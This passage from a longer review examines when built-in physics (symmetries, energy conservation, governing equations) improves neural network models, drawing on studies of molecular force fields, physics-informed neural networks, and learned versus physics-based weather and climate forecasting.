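Most of the benefit came from a simpler assumption, that position changes only through velocity. Many Hamiltonian networks include it by writing the energy as a part due to motion plus a part due to position. When Gruver and colleagues built the assumption into an ordinary network, so that it learned only the acceleration, it matched the Hamiltonian network on many systems. The spring researcher makes the same assumption when she fits αx + βv for the acceleration and takes v as the rate of change of position.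 Otherwise she would have to fit two more coefficients for that rate, and an error in either would build up over a long motion.

A gap remained for systems described by angles, such as a chain of pendulums. In these systems the energy is a much simpler function than the acceleration, so it is easier for a network to learn. The gap vanished when the positions were ordinary coordinates and the two functions were about equally complicated. This part of the advantage therefore comes from the simplicity of the function the network has to learn, not from a limit on what the network can represent.

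The assumption about velocity also holds when there is friction. On pendulums with drag, an ordinary network with this assumption nearly matched a Hamiltonian network with an added term for energy losses, and it used a fraction of the parameters. Gruver and colleagues also tested robots in MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator, where motors and contact with the ground keep changing the energy. On every robot, Hamiltonian networks did worse than plain networks without the assumption, and the networks with the assumption did best. On a magnetic pendulum and a spinning rotor, however, the plain network did slightly better, perhaps because the more structured models were harder to train.

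### Does the advantage last as models grow?

If a built-in symmetry helps only by reducing the data a model needs, a large enough data set should make it unnecessary. The modeller can also easily enlarge the data set by adding rotated copies of the examples, a form of data augmentation.

*Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared two models on simulated scenes in which three to ten rigid objects fall and collide. One was a transformer, the standard design behind language models, and the other was a transformer equivariant under rotations, translations and reflections. Each model saw a scene at two moments and predicted the next. The equivariant model had the lower error at every training budget tested, from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, and by a similar factor each time.

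A second experiment fixed the budget and varied the amount of data by a factor of 100,000. The equivariant model needed less data than the plain transformer, but training the transformer on rotated copies largely closed this gap when it could make enough passes through the data.

Comparing the models by operation count favors the equivariant model, whose calculations run less efficiently on current chips. Two models with the same count could differ tenfold in training time. The transformer also had some physics built in. Like the equivariant model, it treated the parts of a scene as an unordered set and moved each object as a rigid whole.

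Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage of built-in symmetry grows with the training budget. Their networks predicted the energy of a molecule and the forces on its atoms, which chemists otherwise obtain from slow quantum-mechanical calculations. They trained four designs, ranging from no rotation symmetry to a detailed treatment of it, on 34 million molecules, each seen once. The error of each design fell as a power of the training budget, with a larger exponent for designs that represented the symmetry in more detail. If two designs had exponents of 0.2 and 0.3, for example, multiplying the budget by 1,000 would divide their errors by about 4 and 8, doubling the ratio between them. The designs ranked the same when the budget was measured in hours of chip time.

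Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tried two less demanding substitutes for built-in symmetry. Penalizing errors on rotated molecules during training did not bring the same benefit. Averaging an unconstrained network's predictions over rotated versions of a test molecule lowered its error by a constant factor, but the error fell no faster than without averaging as the budget grew.

The tasks and designs in these two studies differ, so the results need not conflict. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found ordinary transformers unstable on their task and used a simpler unconstrained network, which got worse when they added layers. A better unconstrained design might have narrowed the gap. Vadgama, Islam and colleagues reduced this difficulty in *Probing Equivariance and Symmetry Breaking in Convolutional Networks* (2025) by switching symmetries on and off within a single design. On tasks such as predicting molecular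 properties, the more constrained versions did better when the constraint matched the task's geometry, and enlarging the less constrained versions did not fully close the gap.

Other evidence shows that unconstrained networks can predict about as well as equivariant ones. Brehmer and colleagues report that the developers of AlphaFold 3, a protein-structure program, found no benefit in equivariant designs and chose an unconstrained network with augmented data. In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) trained a 730-million-parameter network without built-in rotation symmetry on large collections of materials. It scored 0.924 on a standard test of finding stable materials, against 0.925 for the best equivariant model, and predicted heat conduction more accurately than the leading equivariant models. A smaller version,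 tested on drug-like molecules, had lower force errors than an equivariant model called eSEN in five of seven groups. The most detailed equivariant design in Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's study was also an eSEN model.

The unconstrained network needed more passes through the data because it had to learn the symmetry as well as the chemistry, but each pass took less computation. Bigi and colleagues estimate that the total computation on the molecules was similar for both networks. Building in rotation symmetry therefore seems unnecessary for the highest accuracy, given enough data and a good design. The evidence that it saves data is stronger than the evidence that its advantage grows with scale.

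### Which symmetries can a network learn?

Large unconstrained models for atoms still build in other symmetries. Bigi and colleagues explain why by estimating how many transformed copies of each example a network would need if moving an atom by 0.1 ångström (10 trillionths of a metre) matters.

| Symmetry | Copies of each example |
|---|---|
| Reflection through a point | 2 |
| Rotation, for neighbours up to 4 ångströms away | About 20,000 |
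| Shifting a repeating crystal cell 10 ångströms wide | About 1 million |
| Renumbering 30 identical neighbours | About 10³² |

A large data set contains similar groups of atoms in many orientations, so a network can learn rotational symmetry from it, but a network couldn't learn from the examples in any data set that the numbering of the atoms doesn't matter. Nearly all modern networks for atoms therefore build in symmetry under renumbering and shifts in position, and the debate is mostly about whether to build in rotational symmetry and energy conservation.

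Adding transformed copies to the training data may not be enough by itself. In *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026), when the symmetry included three or more rotations, a network trained on rotated copies never reached the target accuracy that an equivariant network reached. It matched the equivariant network once it also averaged its predictions over rotated versions of each test case. An equivariant network does something like this averaging internally, so it used more computation per prediction in the first comparison.

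Building in a correct symmetry can also fail to improve prediction if the network is poorly designed. *Rotational equivariance and locality in data-driven subgrid-scale closures* (2026) studies simulations of turbulent flow in which a learned model supplies the effect of eddies too small to resolve. One equivariant network had lower errors than ordinary networks at every data set size, whether or not the ordinary networks were also trained on rotated copies of the data. Another equivariant design had higher errors than its unconstrained counterparts at every size. Both respected the same correct symmetry, so the difference must come from what else each design could represent.

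### Orientations missing from the data

Symmetry can help more when the training data cover only some orientations. In *Certified World Models*, Wang (2026) trained networks on states from a 50-degree wedge of a circle and tested them around the full circle. The equivariant network, with about 6,000 weights, had nearly the same error everywhere. Inside the wedge, the errors of ordinary networks fell by a factor of 31 to 166 as they grew from 3,800 to 337,000 weights, and the larger ones beat the equivariant network. Outside it, the largest still had 10 to 155 times the equivariant network's error.

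Rotated copies of the training data can supply information about directions the data leave out, which extra weights cannot. Wang tested this on a different task, PushT, in which a simulated robot pushes a T-shaped block. Without copies, an ordinary network's error over ten steps was 1.8 to 2.8 times as high outside the training wedge as inside it. With rotated copies, the ratio was between 0.93 and 1.02, so augmentation matched the built-in symmetry. Both methods require the modeller to know that the physics is the same in every direction.

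Training on transformed copies of the data is less convenient when symmetries combine. Wang also used a system with six independent sign flips, which have 64 combinations. An equivariant network trained on seven of them predicted all 64 up to rounding error. An ordinary network trained on the same seven failed on combinations of several flips. It had to train on about half of the 64 to predict the rest well.

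A built-in symmetry guarantees that a model's error is the same for all cases the symmetry relates, but not that the error is small. In a test with three-dimensional clouds of points, the equivariant network had the same error at every orientation, but within the training range that error was two to three times as high as that of an ordinary network seven times its size. The guarantee also covers only cases that the symmetry connects to the training data. For example, rotation symmetry makes it possible to predict a swing toward the north from swings toward the east, but it does not help predict a swing of size 3 from swings of size 1, because no rotation turns one into the other.

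### Forces that do not come from an energy

Many networks that simulate atoms predict the potential energy and calculate the forces as its downward slopes, which conserves energy. Predicting the forces directly makes a simulation two to three times faster but doesn't guarantee energy conservation. The mass on the table is a simple example. Suppose a model learns the right pull toward the peg but also a sideways force 1 percent as strong, the coefficient b, which rotation symmetry allows. A mass circling in the direction of that force gains about 6 percent in energy on each turn, so its energy doubles in about 11 turns. A model that learns an energy cannot make this error, because no energy function has slopes that push steadily around a circle.

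Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024), in *The dark side of the forces*, measured the effect in simulations of liquid water. A network that predicted forces directly had about 30 percent higher force errors than the same design with an energy function. In a simulation that should have kept the total energy constant, the water heated by about 7 degrees per picosecond (a trillionth of a second), while with the energy function the temperature only fluctuated around its starting value. Useful simulations often last hundreds or thousands of picoseconds.

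A thermostat, a procedure that adds or removes heat during the simulation, controlled the average temperature but caused other errors. When it acted strongly on each atom separately, the water molecules diffused about five times too slowly. When it acted on all the atoms together, the oxygen atoms were about 10 degrees too hot and the hydrogen atoms about 4 degrees too cold.

Augmentation cannot teach energy conservation the way it teaches rotation. Energy conservation restricts how each force changes when any atom moves, and no transformed copy of an example can express that restriction. A training penalty could teach it, but would require many extra calculations for every example. Since the true forces conserve energy, a more accurate model usually violates conservation less, and Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti expect some of the problems caused by these violations to shrink as data sets grow.

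The 2026 work only partly supports that expectation. Direct-force models did well on several benchmarks, but Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues found that models with force errors no higher than those of energy-based models often did worse in practical calculations. A low error on separate arrangements of atoms therefore doesn't show that a model will stay accurate in a long simulation.

Deriving forces from an energy function does not guarantee a stable simulation. *From Evaluation to Design* (2026) tested one network over 100 picoseconds, with forces predicted directly and with forces derived from an energy. The directly predicted forces failed to conserve energy, as expected. The energy-based version also failed when its energy jumped slightly as atoms entered or left each other's lists of nearest neighbours, but it succeeded after the researchers made those changes smooth.

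The most practical approach so far combines direct and energy-based forces. Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti used direct forces at every step and corrected them with energy-based forces at every eighth step. The results were almost indistinguishable from those of a fully energy-based simulation and took about 20 percent more computing time than direct forces alone. *Faster Molecular Dynamics with Neural Network Potentials* (2026) develops the same idea with a small, fast model that imitates a larger one. The small model does not conserve energy, but it has built-in rotation symmetry and its forces sum to zero, which helps it match the larger model closely.

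### When a symmetry holds only approximately

Networks that learn a symmetry from data usually learn it imperfectly. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) scored force models on how closely they respected rotational symmetry. Models with the symmetry built in scored above 0.98, and models without it scored close to zero. The paper recommends training on more rotated copies of the data, a known and easy remedy. Some networks that did not enforce reflection symmetry learned it almost exactly, while others of the same construction did not, and training set size did not explain the difference.

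Such violations are often harmless. In long simulations, rotating the atoms at random before each prediction keeps the errors from building up in one direction. Exact symmetry can also keep a model from finding a more stable structure. For example, a search for titanium's stable low-temperature structure can start from a different, unstable arrangement, a perfectly symmetric cube. The net force on each atom there is zero, so an exactly equivariant model leaves the atoms where they are. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues used an unconstrained network whose slight asymmetry was enough to move the atoms into a more stable arrangement. The same asymmetry can mislead software that classifies crystals by their symmetry, so they recommend looser tolerances or averaging over rotations.

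Some systems are only approximately symmetric. Suppose the spring on the table is 10 percent stiffer along y than along x. The best rotationally symmetric law uses a stiffness halfway between the two, which adds 0.005 to the squared error when x and y each have variance 1. By the formula above, imposing the symmetry also reduces estimation error by 0.5/(n − 3). The two effects are equal at 103 measurements, so imposing the symmetry improves predictions with fewer measurements and worsens them with more.

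Wang ran a similar test by making a simulated system gradually stiffer in one direction and training only on data from a wedge of directions. With exact symmetry, the equivariant network was 68 to 320 times more accurate than the ordinary one outside the wedge. Its error there grew smoothly as the symmetry weakened, and eventually the ordinary network did better, even though the wedge covered too few directions for that network to learn the asymmetry properly.

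A modeller can also keep the symmetric design and supply the missing information. Vadgama and colleagues worked with three-dimensional shapes that all stand in a standard orientation. If every chair in a collection is upright, knowing which way is up helps to tell the seat from the back, but a network that ignores orientation cannot use that information. Giving their network a reference direction consistently improved its results.

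An unconstrained network can learn a partial symmetry from data that exhibit it. *Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks* (2026) trained networks on flow through a channel. In the middle of the channel, where eddies occur in many orientations, the networks became steadily more equivariant with more training examples, even without rotated copies of the examples. Close to the walls, which give the flow a preferred direction, this trend was weaker.

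## Does adding known physical equations improve learned models?

A modeller sometimes knows all or most of the equation that governs a system, as well as its symmetries. She can combine the equation with measurements in a physics-informed neural network (PINN), which is trained to match the measurements and satisfy the equation.

### A penalty for breaking the equation

The networks in the earlier spring examples took a position and a velocity and returned an acceleration. A PINN for the same spring takes a time t and returns the position x̂(t) itself. Suppose the researcher has noisy readings x₁, x₂ and so on from times t₁, t₂ and so on, and knows that the acceleration is −x − 0.1v. She trains the network to make this sum as small as possible:

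loss = average of (x̂(tᵢ) − xᵢ)² + μ × average of (x̂″(sⱼ) + 0.1x̂′(sⱼ) + x̂(sⱼ))².

The first average is the misfit to the data. In the second, x̂′ and x̂″ are the velocity and acceleration of the predicted motion, which software can calculate exactly from the network. The bracket is zero wherever the predicted motion obeys the law. The times sⱼ can fall where there are no readings, so the equation can guide the network across gaps in the data. The weight μ sets the size of the penalty for violating the law.

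A mass at rest at x = 0 obeys the law perfectly, and so does every damped swing, so the researcher needs the readings, not just the penalty, to determine which motion took place. If μ is very large, the network can produce only motions that the law permits. Each is determined by its starting position and velocity, so she is fitting two numbers, however many weights the network has. With 20 readings, each with a typical error of 0.1, her curve would typically be off by about 0.03.

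Suppose she leaves friction out of the penalty, and her readings cover the first 20 units of time, in which the real swing shrinks from 1 to about 0.37. The best frictionless motion has a swing of constant size and differs from the real motion by an average squared error of 0.016. The real motion fits the readings but breaks the frictionless equation, which adds a penalty of 0.0022μ. If μ is 1, the real motion has the lower loss, so the model can still fit the data despite her mistake. If μ is 20, the frictionless motion has the lower loss, and the penalty behaves almost like a hard constraint.

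### When an equation speeds up learning

Doumèche and colleagues analyse a loss of this kind with an added penalty on roughness. For linear equations, they show that minimising this loss amounts to kernel regression, which predicts each new value as a weighted combination of the training values. They use this result to calculate how fast the error shrinks as the number of measurements grows.

In their very simple worked example, the assumed law is that a function of one variable has zero slope and is therefore constant. Without the law, the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/3), where n is the number of measurements. With the law, if it is exactly true, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n. So, apart from a slowly growing factor, a thousand times more data reduce the error 100-fold without the law and 1,000-fold with it.

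If the law is only roughly true, the bound on the error has two parts. One shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of measurements, and the other shrinks as n^(−2/3) and is proportional to how badly the true function breaks the law. If all the constants are 1 and the violation is 0.1, the two parts are equal at 1,000 measurements. With fewer, the model learns almost as fast as if the law were exact, and with more it falls back to the slower rate. The error still shrinks at least at the usual rate, so a wrong equation does not leave a permanent error, whereas a wrong hard constraint would.

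This is the same tradeoff as in the friction example, where a false law predicted better until the data became plentiful. The guarantee is limited, though. Bona-Pellissier, Meanti and colleagues (2026) point out in *PIKS* that existing results for kernel methods mostly assume that the true function belongs to the class the method searches. They add that the complexity of neural networks and their training has hindered a comparable theory for PINNs.

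The neural network may not be the important part of a PINN. *Physics-informed kernel learning* (Doumèche, Bach and colleagues, 2024) turns the kernel method into a practical algorithm that can beat PINNs on both accuracy and computing time.

### Counting the freedom an equation leaves

Koshizuka and Sato (2025), in *Understanding Generalization in Physics Informed Models through Affine Variety Dimensions*, generalize the idea that the researcher is "fitting two numbers." They study models that are weighted sums of d fixed functions, with adjustable weights. Requiring the sum to satisfy a differential equation restricts the weights to a set, possibly curved, whose dimension is the number of directions in which they can still vary. In their error bound, this dimension plays the role that d plays in ordinary regression, and d itself matters much less. The result covers both linear and nonlinear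 equations.

The first example is a frictionless spring, modeled as a sum of sines and cosines of many frequencies. The solutions to the spring's equation form a set of dimension 2, however many frequencies the model includes. When trained on a few noisy readings, ordinary regression became less accurate as the number of frequencies grew, while regression that included the equation stayed equally accurate. With friction, the dimension would still be 2, but it would be 3 if the researcher also had to fit an unknown friction coefficient.

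The dimension is not always so small. A heated rod's future depends on the starting temperature at every point along it, not on just two starting numbers as a spring's does. For the heat equation, Koshizuka and Sato find that the dimension grows with the spatial detail the model can represent. In one test with a nonlinear version, a model with 2,010 weights had only 10 remaining degrees of freedom, and adding the equation reduced the squared error from 1.12 to 0.26. For a simpler equation that describes growth or decay over time, a model with 200 weights had one degree of freedom, and the error fell from 0.63 to 0.011.

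They also tested a correct equation with an unsuitable model class by removing the spring's true frequency from the list of waves and training on ten readings. The squared error was about 1.43, nearly all of it approximation error. Doubling the number of waves did not help, because the only mixture of waves with the wrong frequencies that satisfies the spring's equation is the one in which every weight is zero. Imposing the correct equation on this class therefore leaves a very parsimonious model that predicts no motion.

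### Why training often fails

The theory describes the function with the lowest loss, but training may not find it. Aditi Krishnapriyan and co-authors showed this in 2021, in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*. In one test, on waves that travel without changing shape, PINNs learned slow waves well, but for fast ones the error was nearly as large as the wave itself. The networks could represent the fast waves, since the same networks learned them when trained differently, for instance by starting with a slow wave and gradually raising the speed. Training them differently reduced the error by a factor of ten to a hundred.

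The spring without friction shows why such a penalty can be hard to minimise. Suppose the predicted motion is off by a ripple of size 0.01 that oscillates ten times as fast as the spring. The ripple adds only 0.00005 to the misfit, but its acceleration is 100 times its size, so it adds about 0.49 to the penalty. An error at the spring's own frequency adds nothing to the penalty, whatever its size. Gradient descent must take tiny steps to avoid overshooting when it corrects the ripple, so it makes very slow progress on errors that barely change the penalty.

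Researchers have since found several partial remedies, including rebalancing the terms of the loss during training, fitting early times before later ones, and using training methods that take the curvature of the loss into account. PINNs now solve many problems they failed on in 2021, but the remedies need tuning, and some equations remain difficult.

When the modeller knows the whole equation, a standard numerical method can usually solve it quickly and with a known error, so it is a natural baseline for PINNs. In 2024, Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim reviewed articles on machine learning for equations related to fluids. Of 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard numerical method, 60 had compared against a weak baseline, such as an outdated method or one running at needlessly high accuracy. PINNs make more sense when the equation is incomplete, or when the modeller has scattered measurements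 and doesn't know the starting state.

### Predicting beyond the training window

The penalty applies only at the times the researcher chose. If she trained the spring's PINN on times from 0 to 1, the penalty did not cover later times, and the PINN may predict any motion at time 5. A numerical solver avoids this problem because it applies the equation at every step for as long as it runs.

In *SPIKE*, Miñoza (2026) proposes a remedy that appeals directly to parsimony. A second component turns the predicted state into 64 features and penalizes changes in these features that don't follow a linear rule, dz/dt = Az, where A is a table of numbers. For the spring, position and velocity already obey such a rule, and three of the table's four entries are non-zero. Nonlinear systems need more features. The full version, SPIKE, also has a penalty that pushes entries of A to zero, so that few features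 influence each other. PIKE omits this penalty, so comparing the two can show whether having few non-zero entries matters.

Miñoza trained the networks on times from 0 to 1 and tested them on times from 3 to 5. The table shows the plain PINN's error divided by each method's error, so values below 1 mean a worse result. For PIKE, it shows the best of three variants.

| Equation | PIKE | SPIKE |
|---|---|---|
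| Heat flow | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Travelling wave | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Burgers (steepening waves in a fluid) | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Korteweg–de Vries (solitary water waves) | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Schrödinger (quantum waves) | 1.1 | 24 |

The linear rule helped in several cases, but requiring few entries clearly helped in only one of the five. In a separate test on the chaotic Lorenz system, changing the strength of that requirement had "minimal effect".

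These results are weak evidence that parsimony extends a PINN's range. The scores measure how far the predicted motion violates the equation, not how far it is from the true motion, so a prediction that a spring stops at x = 0 and stays there would score perfectly. In the most striking result, which does compare predicted with true motion, two PIKE variants and SPIKE stayed within 50 percent of the true path of the Lorenz system for 12.9 seconds, against 0.07 seconds for the plain PINN. But small errors in this system grow by a factor of about 2.7 every 1.1 seconds, so a model could stay that close for 12.9 seconds only if it started with an error of a few millionths. The reported errors in the first 1.1 seconds were far larger. In the paper's own test of other settings, every version stayed within 50 percent for only 0.07 seconds, including one with the original settings.

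### Weather: equations against data

Weather forecasting is a much larger test, because simulators and purely learned models now forecast the same weather every day. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a simulator that solves equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture around the globe, with separate formulas for processes smaller than its grid, such as clouds. Counted by its components, the simulator is one of the least parsimonious models in science, but it is much more parsimonious in its constraints, because the equations allow only one forecast from each starting state and forecasters do not refit them to each day's weather.

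Learned models such as GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi contain none of these equations. They are neural networks trained to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the current one, using data from 1979 onwards from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. They still depend on physics indirectly, because ECMWF made ERA5 by combining observations with its simulator, and most learned models also need a starting state that the simulator helped to produce.

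Learned models usually forecast weather more accurately than physics-based models in ordinary conditions. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared three learned models with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast, over all land outside Antarctica in 2020. GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature more accurately than HRES at most lead times, and all three learned models predicted wind more accurately at nearly all lead times.

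Forecasters also run ensembles, sets of forecasts that show the range of possible outcomes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two learned ensembles with the ensemble from ECMWF's simulator on near-ground temperatures in 2022. On a score that covers the whole range of predicted outcomes, Google's WeatherNext 2 was 25 percent better than the simulator three days ahead, and WeatherGen, an operational version of Google's GenCast, was 17 percent better.

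These results agree with the evidence from large networks. A model trained on four decades of global data does not need a small model class or built-in equations to generalise well. The simulator's constraints may even hurt here. Wessel and colleagues note that its approximate formulas limit how it can represent surface conditions, while a learned model can adapt to them.

A small correction to the simulator removed much of the difference. Wessel and colleagues fitted a six-coefficient correction for each place and lead time, using forecasts from 2018 and 2019. Four of the coefficients shift and scale the average forecast and adjust for the season, and two adjust the spread. The correction made the simulator 14 percent better, nearly as good as WeatherGen. It is too rigid to forecast anything by itself, and it works because the simulator's forecasts are already fairly accurate.

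### Record-breaking weather

Physical equations ought to have an advantage in predicting weather outside past experience, which is the weather forecasters care about most. Zhang and colleagues collected every case in 2020 in which a place broke its 1979 to 2017 record for that calendar month. Counting each grid point and time separately, they found 162,751 cases of record heat, 32,991 of record cold and 53,345 of record wind. HRES, a physical simulator, was more accurate on these cases than all three learned models at almost every lead time. The learned models underestimated both heat and cold, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. Zhang and colleagues concluded that such models behave as if their predictions had a soft cap near the most extreme training data, while physical principles allow a simulator to predict more extreme values.

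Part of this pattern would appear even in a perfect forecast of the average. GraphCast learned by minimising squared error, which leads a model to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Pangu-Weather and FuXi minimised absolute error, which leads to the median, and for a bell curve the median equals the average. Suppose tomorrow's temperature follows a bell curve centred on 40 degrees with a standard deviation of 1 degree, and a model correctly predicts 40. On days that turn out hotter than 41, the forecast is 1.5 degrees too low on average, and on days hotter than 42, it is 2.4 degrees too low. The model seems to do worse the more extreme the event, even though it predicts the average correctly. HRES instead predicts one possible course of the weather, which can reach extreme values.

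Zhang and colleagues knew of this difficulty, so they also compared cases that both models had forecast to be records, and they examined false alarms as well as missed records. The simulator still did better in these comparisons.

Two studies from October 2026 avoid the problem by testing ensembles, which give the probability of a record instead of a single temperature. Zhang and colleagues had expected learned ensembles to have the same weakness because they learn from the same data, but Wessel and colleagues found that this was not the case for heat.

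| Ensemble | Better than the simulator at forecasting record heat, three days ahead | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% |
| Simulator with six-coefficient correction | 14% | 9–16% |
| Simulator | – | 39–45% |

The simulator's ensemble was too narrow, and at some lead times more than 40% of records fell outside it. The correction fixed this as well as the learned models did, but it made the forecasts too wide, giving records about 1.4 times the probability they should have had.

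The choice of reference data can change such rankings. WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen lose most of their advantage when the reference is ERA5 instead of ECMWF's more recent analyses. The analyses contain 795,818 record cases and ERA5 contains 622,799, but only 317,268 appear in both. Readings from 5,778 weather stations are a better check, because neither learned model trained on them directly. Measured against the stations, WeatherNext 2 was still 10 to 19 percent better than the simulator at forecasting records.

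Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, compared forecasts at thresholds increasingly far beyond the old records. Two days ahead, four learned ensembles were 18 to 34 percent better than the simulator at the record itself and 55 to 62 percent better at two standard deviations beyond it. Most of the gain came from days when no such record occurred, so it is not clear evidence that the learned models extrapolate well. Against ERA5, the simulator gave extreme heat about eight times as much probability as its frequency justified, so the learned models won mainly by raising fewer false alarms. Only 28 cases of such extreme heat occurred, and on those the forecasts from WeatherNext 2 were about 18 percent worse than the simulator's. Since the records come from ERA5, the simulator may also score worse because its climate differs slightly from that of ERA5.

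For cold, the learned ensembles did better than the simulator even on observed extremes. Results for wind were mixed. Some learned ensembles lost their advantage at the most extreme thresholds and longest lead times, and one small model was worse than the simulator throughout. When Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison of single forecasts, the ranking for temperature depended on the reference data, but HRES still had smaller errors on observed wind records whichever reference they used.

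A local record is also a weak test of extrapolation. A temperature that London has never had may be common in Madrid, and a global model is trained on data from both cities. The learned models may therefore be interpolating between places when they predict a local record.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

A cleaner experiment removes the extremes from the training data everywhere. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, retrained the weather model FourCastNet without any moment when a tropical storm's central pressure fell below 988 hectopascals. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so this roughly excludes storms of Category 3 and above. They then tested the model on 20 storms of Category 5, the strongest class. For comparison, they trained one version on all the data and another on data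 with the same number of ordinary moments removed at random.

The three versions forecast everyday weather equally well. The two trained on strong storms also forecast the Category 5 storms fairly well, but the version trained without strong storms failed to. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all forecasts from the first two reached Category 5 strength, with a pressure below 970 hectopascals, while no forecast from the third fell below 980 hectopascals. When the researchers started the third version from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken.

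The experiment resembles training a model on small swings of the spring and then testing it with the mass released from three times as far. It supports Rowan's view that learning from data cannot replace the governing equation outside the training range. All the versions had nearly the same average scores, so a good average score is weak evidence that a model will extrapolate well.

A physical equation has no threshold of this kind. Away from the ground, the wind in a tropical storm approximately obeys the balance

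g × (slope of the pressure surface) = V²/r + fV,

where V is the wind speed, r the distance from the centre, g the strength of gravity and f a number that depends on the earth's rotation and the latitude. Take a wind of 50 metres per second at 50 kilometres from the centre. If the slope doubles, the equation gives a wind of about 71 metres per second, whether or not anyone has ever measured such a storm.

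Sun and colleagues checked whether the forecasts obeyed this balance. ERA5 obeyed it, but within about 200 kilometres of the centre neither the restricted version nor the one trained on all the data did. This violation cannot explain the difference between the two versions, because the one trained on all the data still forecast the strong storms. Adding the balance as a constraint would make the forecasts more consistent, but the experiment does not show whether it would help them extrapolate.

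The model could still forecast some Category 5 storms in the western Pacific or the North Atlantic when the researchers removed strong storms from only that ocean, because it had learned from the other one. For 3 of 13 storms in the western Pacific, it matched the version trained on all the data. The training data also contained many deep low-pressure systems from outside the tropics, but these did not help in the same way. They draw their energy from temperature differences between air masses, while tropical storms draw theirs from the condensation of water vapour. The model could transfer what it had learned only between storms with the same source of energy, even when other storms had the same pressure.

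### Simulators with learned parts

A hybrid model keeps established equations and learns the rest. NeuralGCM, which researchers at Google and their collaborators published in 2024, solves the equations for large-scale air flow and uses a neural network for the effects of clouds and other processes too small for the grid. The network is trained to make the whole system forecast well. NeuralGCM matched the accuracy of ECMWF's ensemble up to 15 days ahead and also ran stably for simulated decades, which is hard for purely learned models.

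NeuralGCM's developers report that, despite its physical equations, it does not extrapolate to substantially different future climates. This is probably because its learned part still has to respond to conditions outside its training data, even if the equations remain valid. The two studies of record-breaking weather do not settle whether a hybrid handles extremes better than a purely learned model. Neither includes NeuralGCM in its main comparison, partly because it does not predict the temperature near the ground.

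### A warmer climate

Climate projection requires extrapolation because it predicts conditions that have not yet occurred. Full simulators take so long to run that researchers train faster models, called emulators, to imitate them. *The Impact of Internal Variability on Benchmarking Deep Learning Climate Emulators* (Lütjens et al., 2025) compares ClimaX, a network with about 100 million parameters, to pattern scaling, in which the change at each place is a fixed multiple of the change in global average temperature. If a town has warmed 1.5 times as fast as the globe, pattern scaling predicts that it will continue to do so.

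Pattern scaling was more accurate for three of the four variables, including temperature and rainfall. The researchers attributed much of the network's poorer performance to noise. Rainfall varies greatly from year to year by chance, and the benchmark averaged only three simulations for each emissions scenario, so flexible models fitted the chance variation. With averages over 50 simulations, pattern scaling was still more accurate for temperature, but a neural network could beat it for rainfall.

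This is what the argument about noise predicts. The assumption of proportionality is close to correct for temperature, so more data did not remove the rigid model's advantage. Pattern scaling succeeds here even though it is not a law of physics.

Conservation laws help less with this kind of extrapolation. In a 2021 paper, Tom Beucler and co-authors built networks that imitate the effects of clouds in a climate model and made them conserve quantities such as energy and mass up to rounding error, without any loss of accuracy. But networks that obeyed these laws could still fail in a warmer climate, because the laws constrain how much energy leaves a column of air in total, but not the height at which the warming occurs.

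Changing a network's inputs helped it generalise to a warmer climate in *Climate-invariant machine learning* (Beucler et al., 2024). The paper replaced some inputs with versions that stay within the same range as the climate warms. For example, air can hold about 7 percent more water vapour for each degree of warming, so in a world 4 degrees warmer the wettest air contains about 30 percent more vapour than any air in the training data. Relative humidity, the amount of vapour as a share of the maximum, still lies mostly between 0 and 100 percent, so a network that uses it no longer has to extrapolate in that input.

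Replacing one measure of humidity with another as the network's input comes close to a test of physical knowledge without added parsimony. Someone who knows the temperature and pressure can convert either measure into the other, so the new input removes no information. The network also keeps all its weights and is about as flexible as before. It still predicts better outside its training data, because the modeller knew which measure would stay within the range seen in training.
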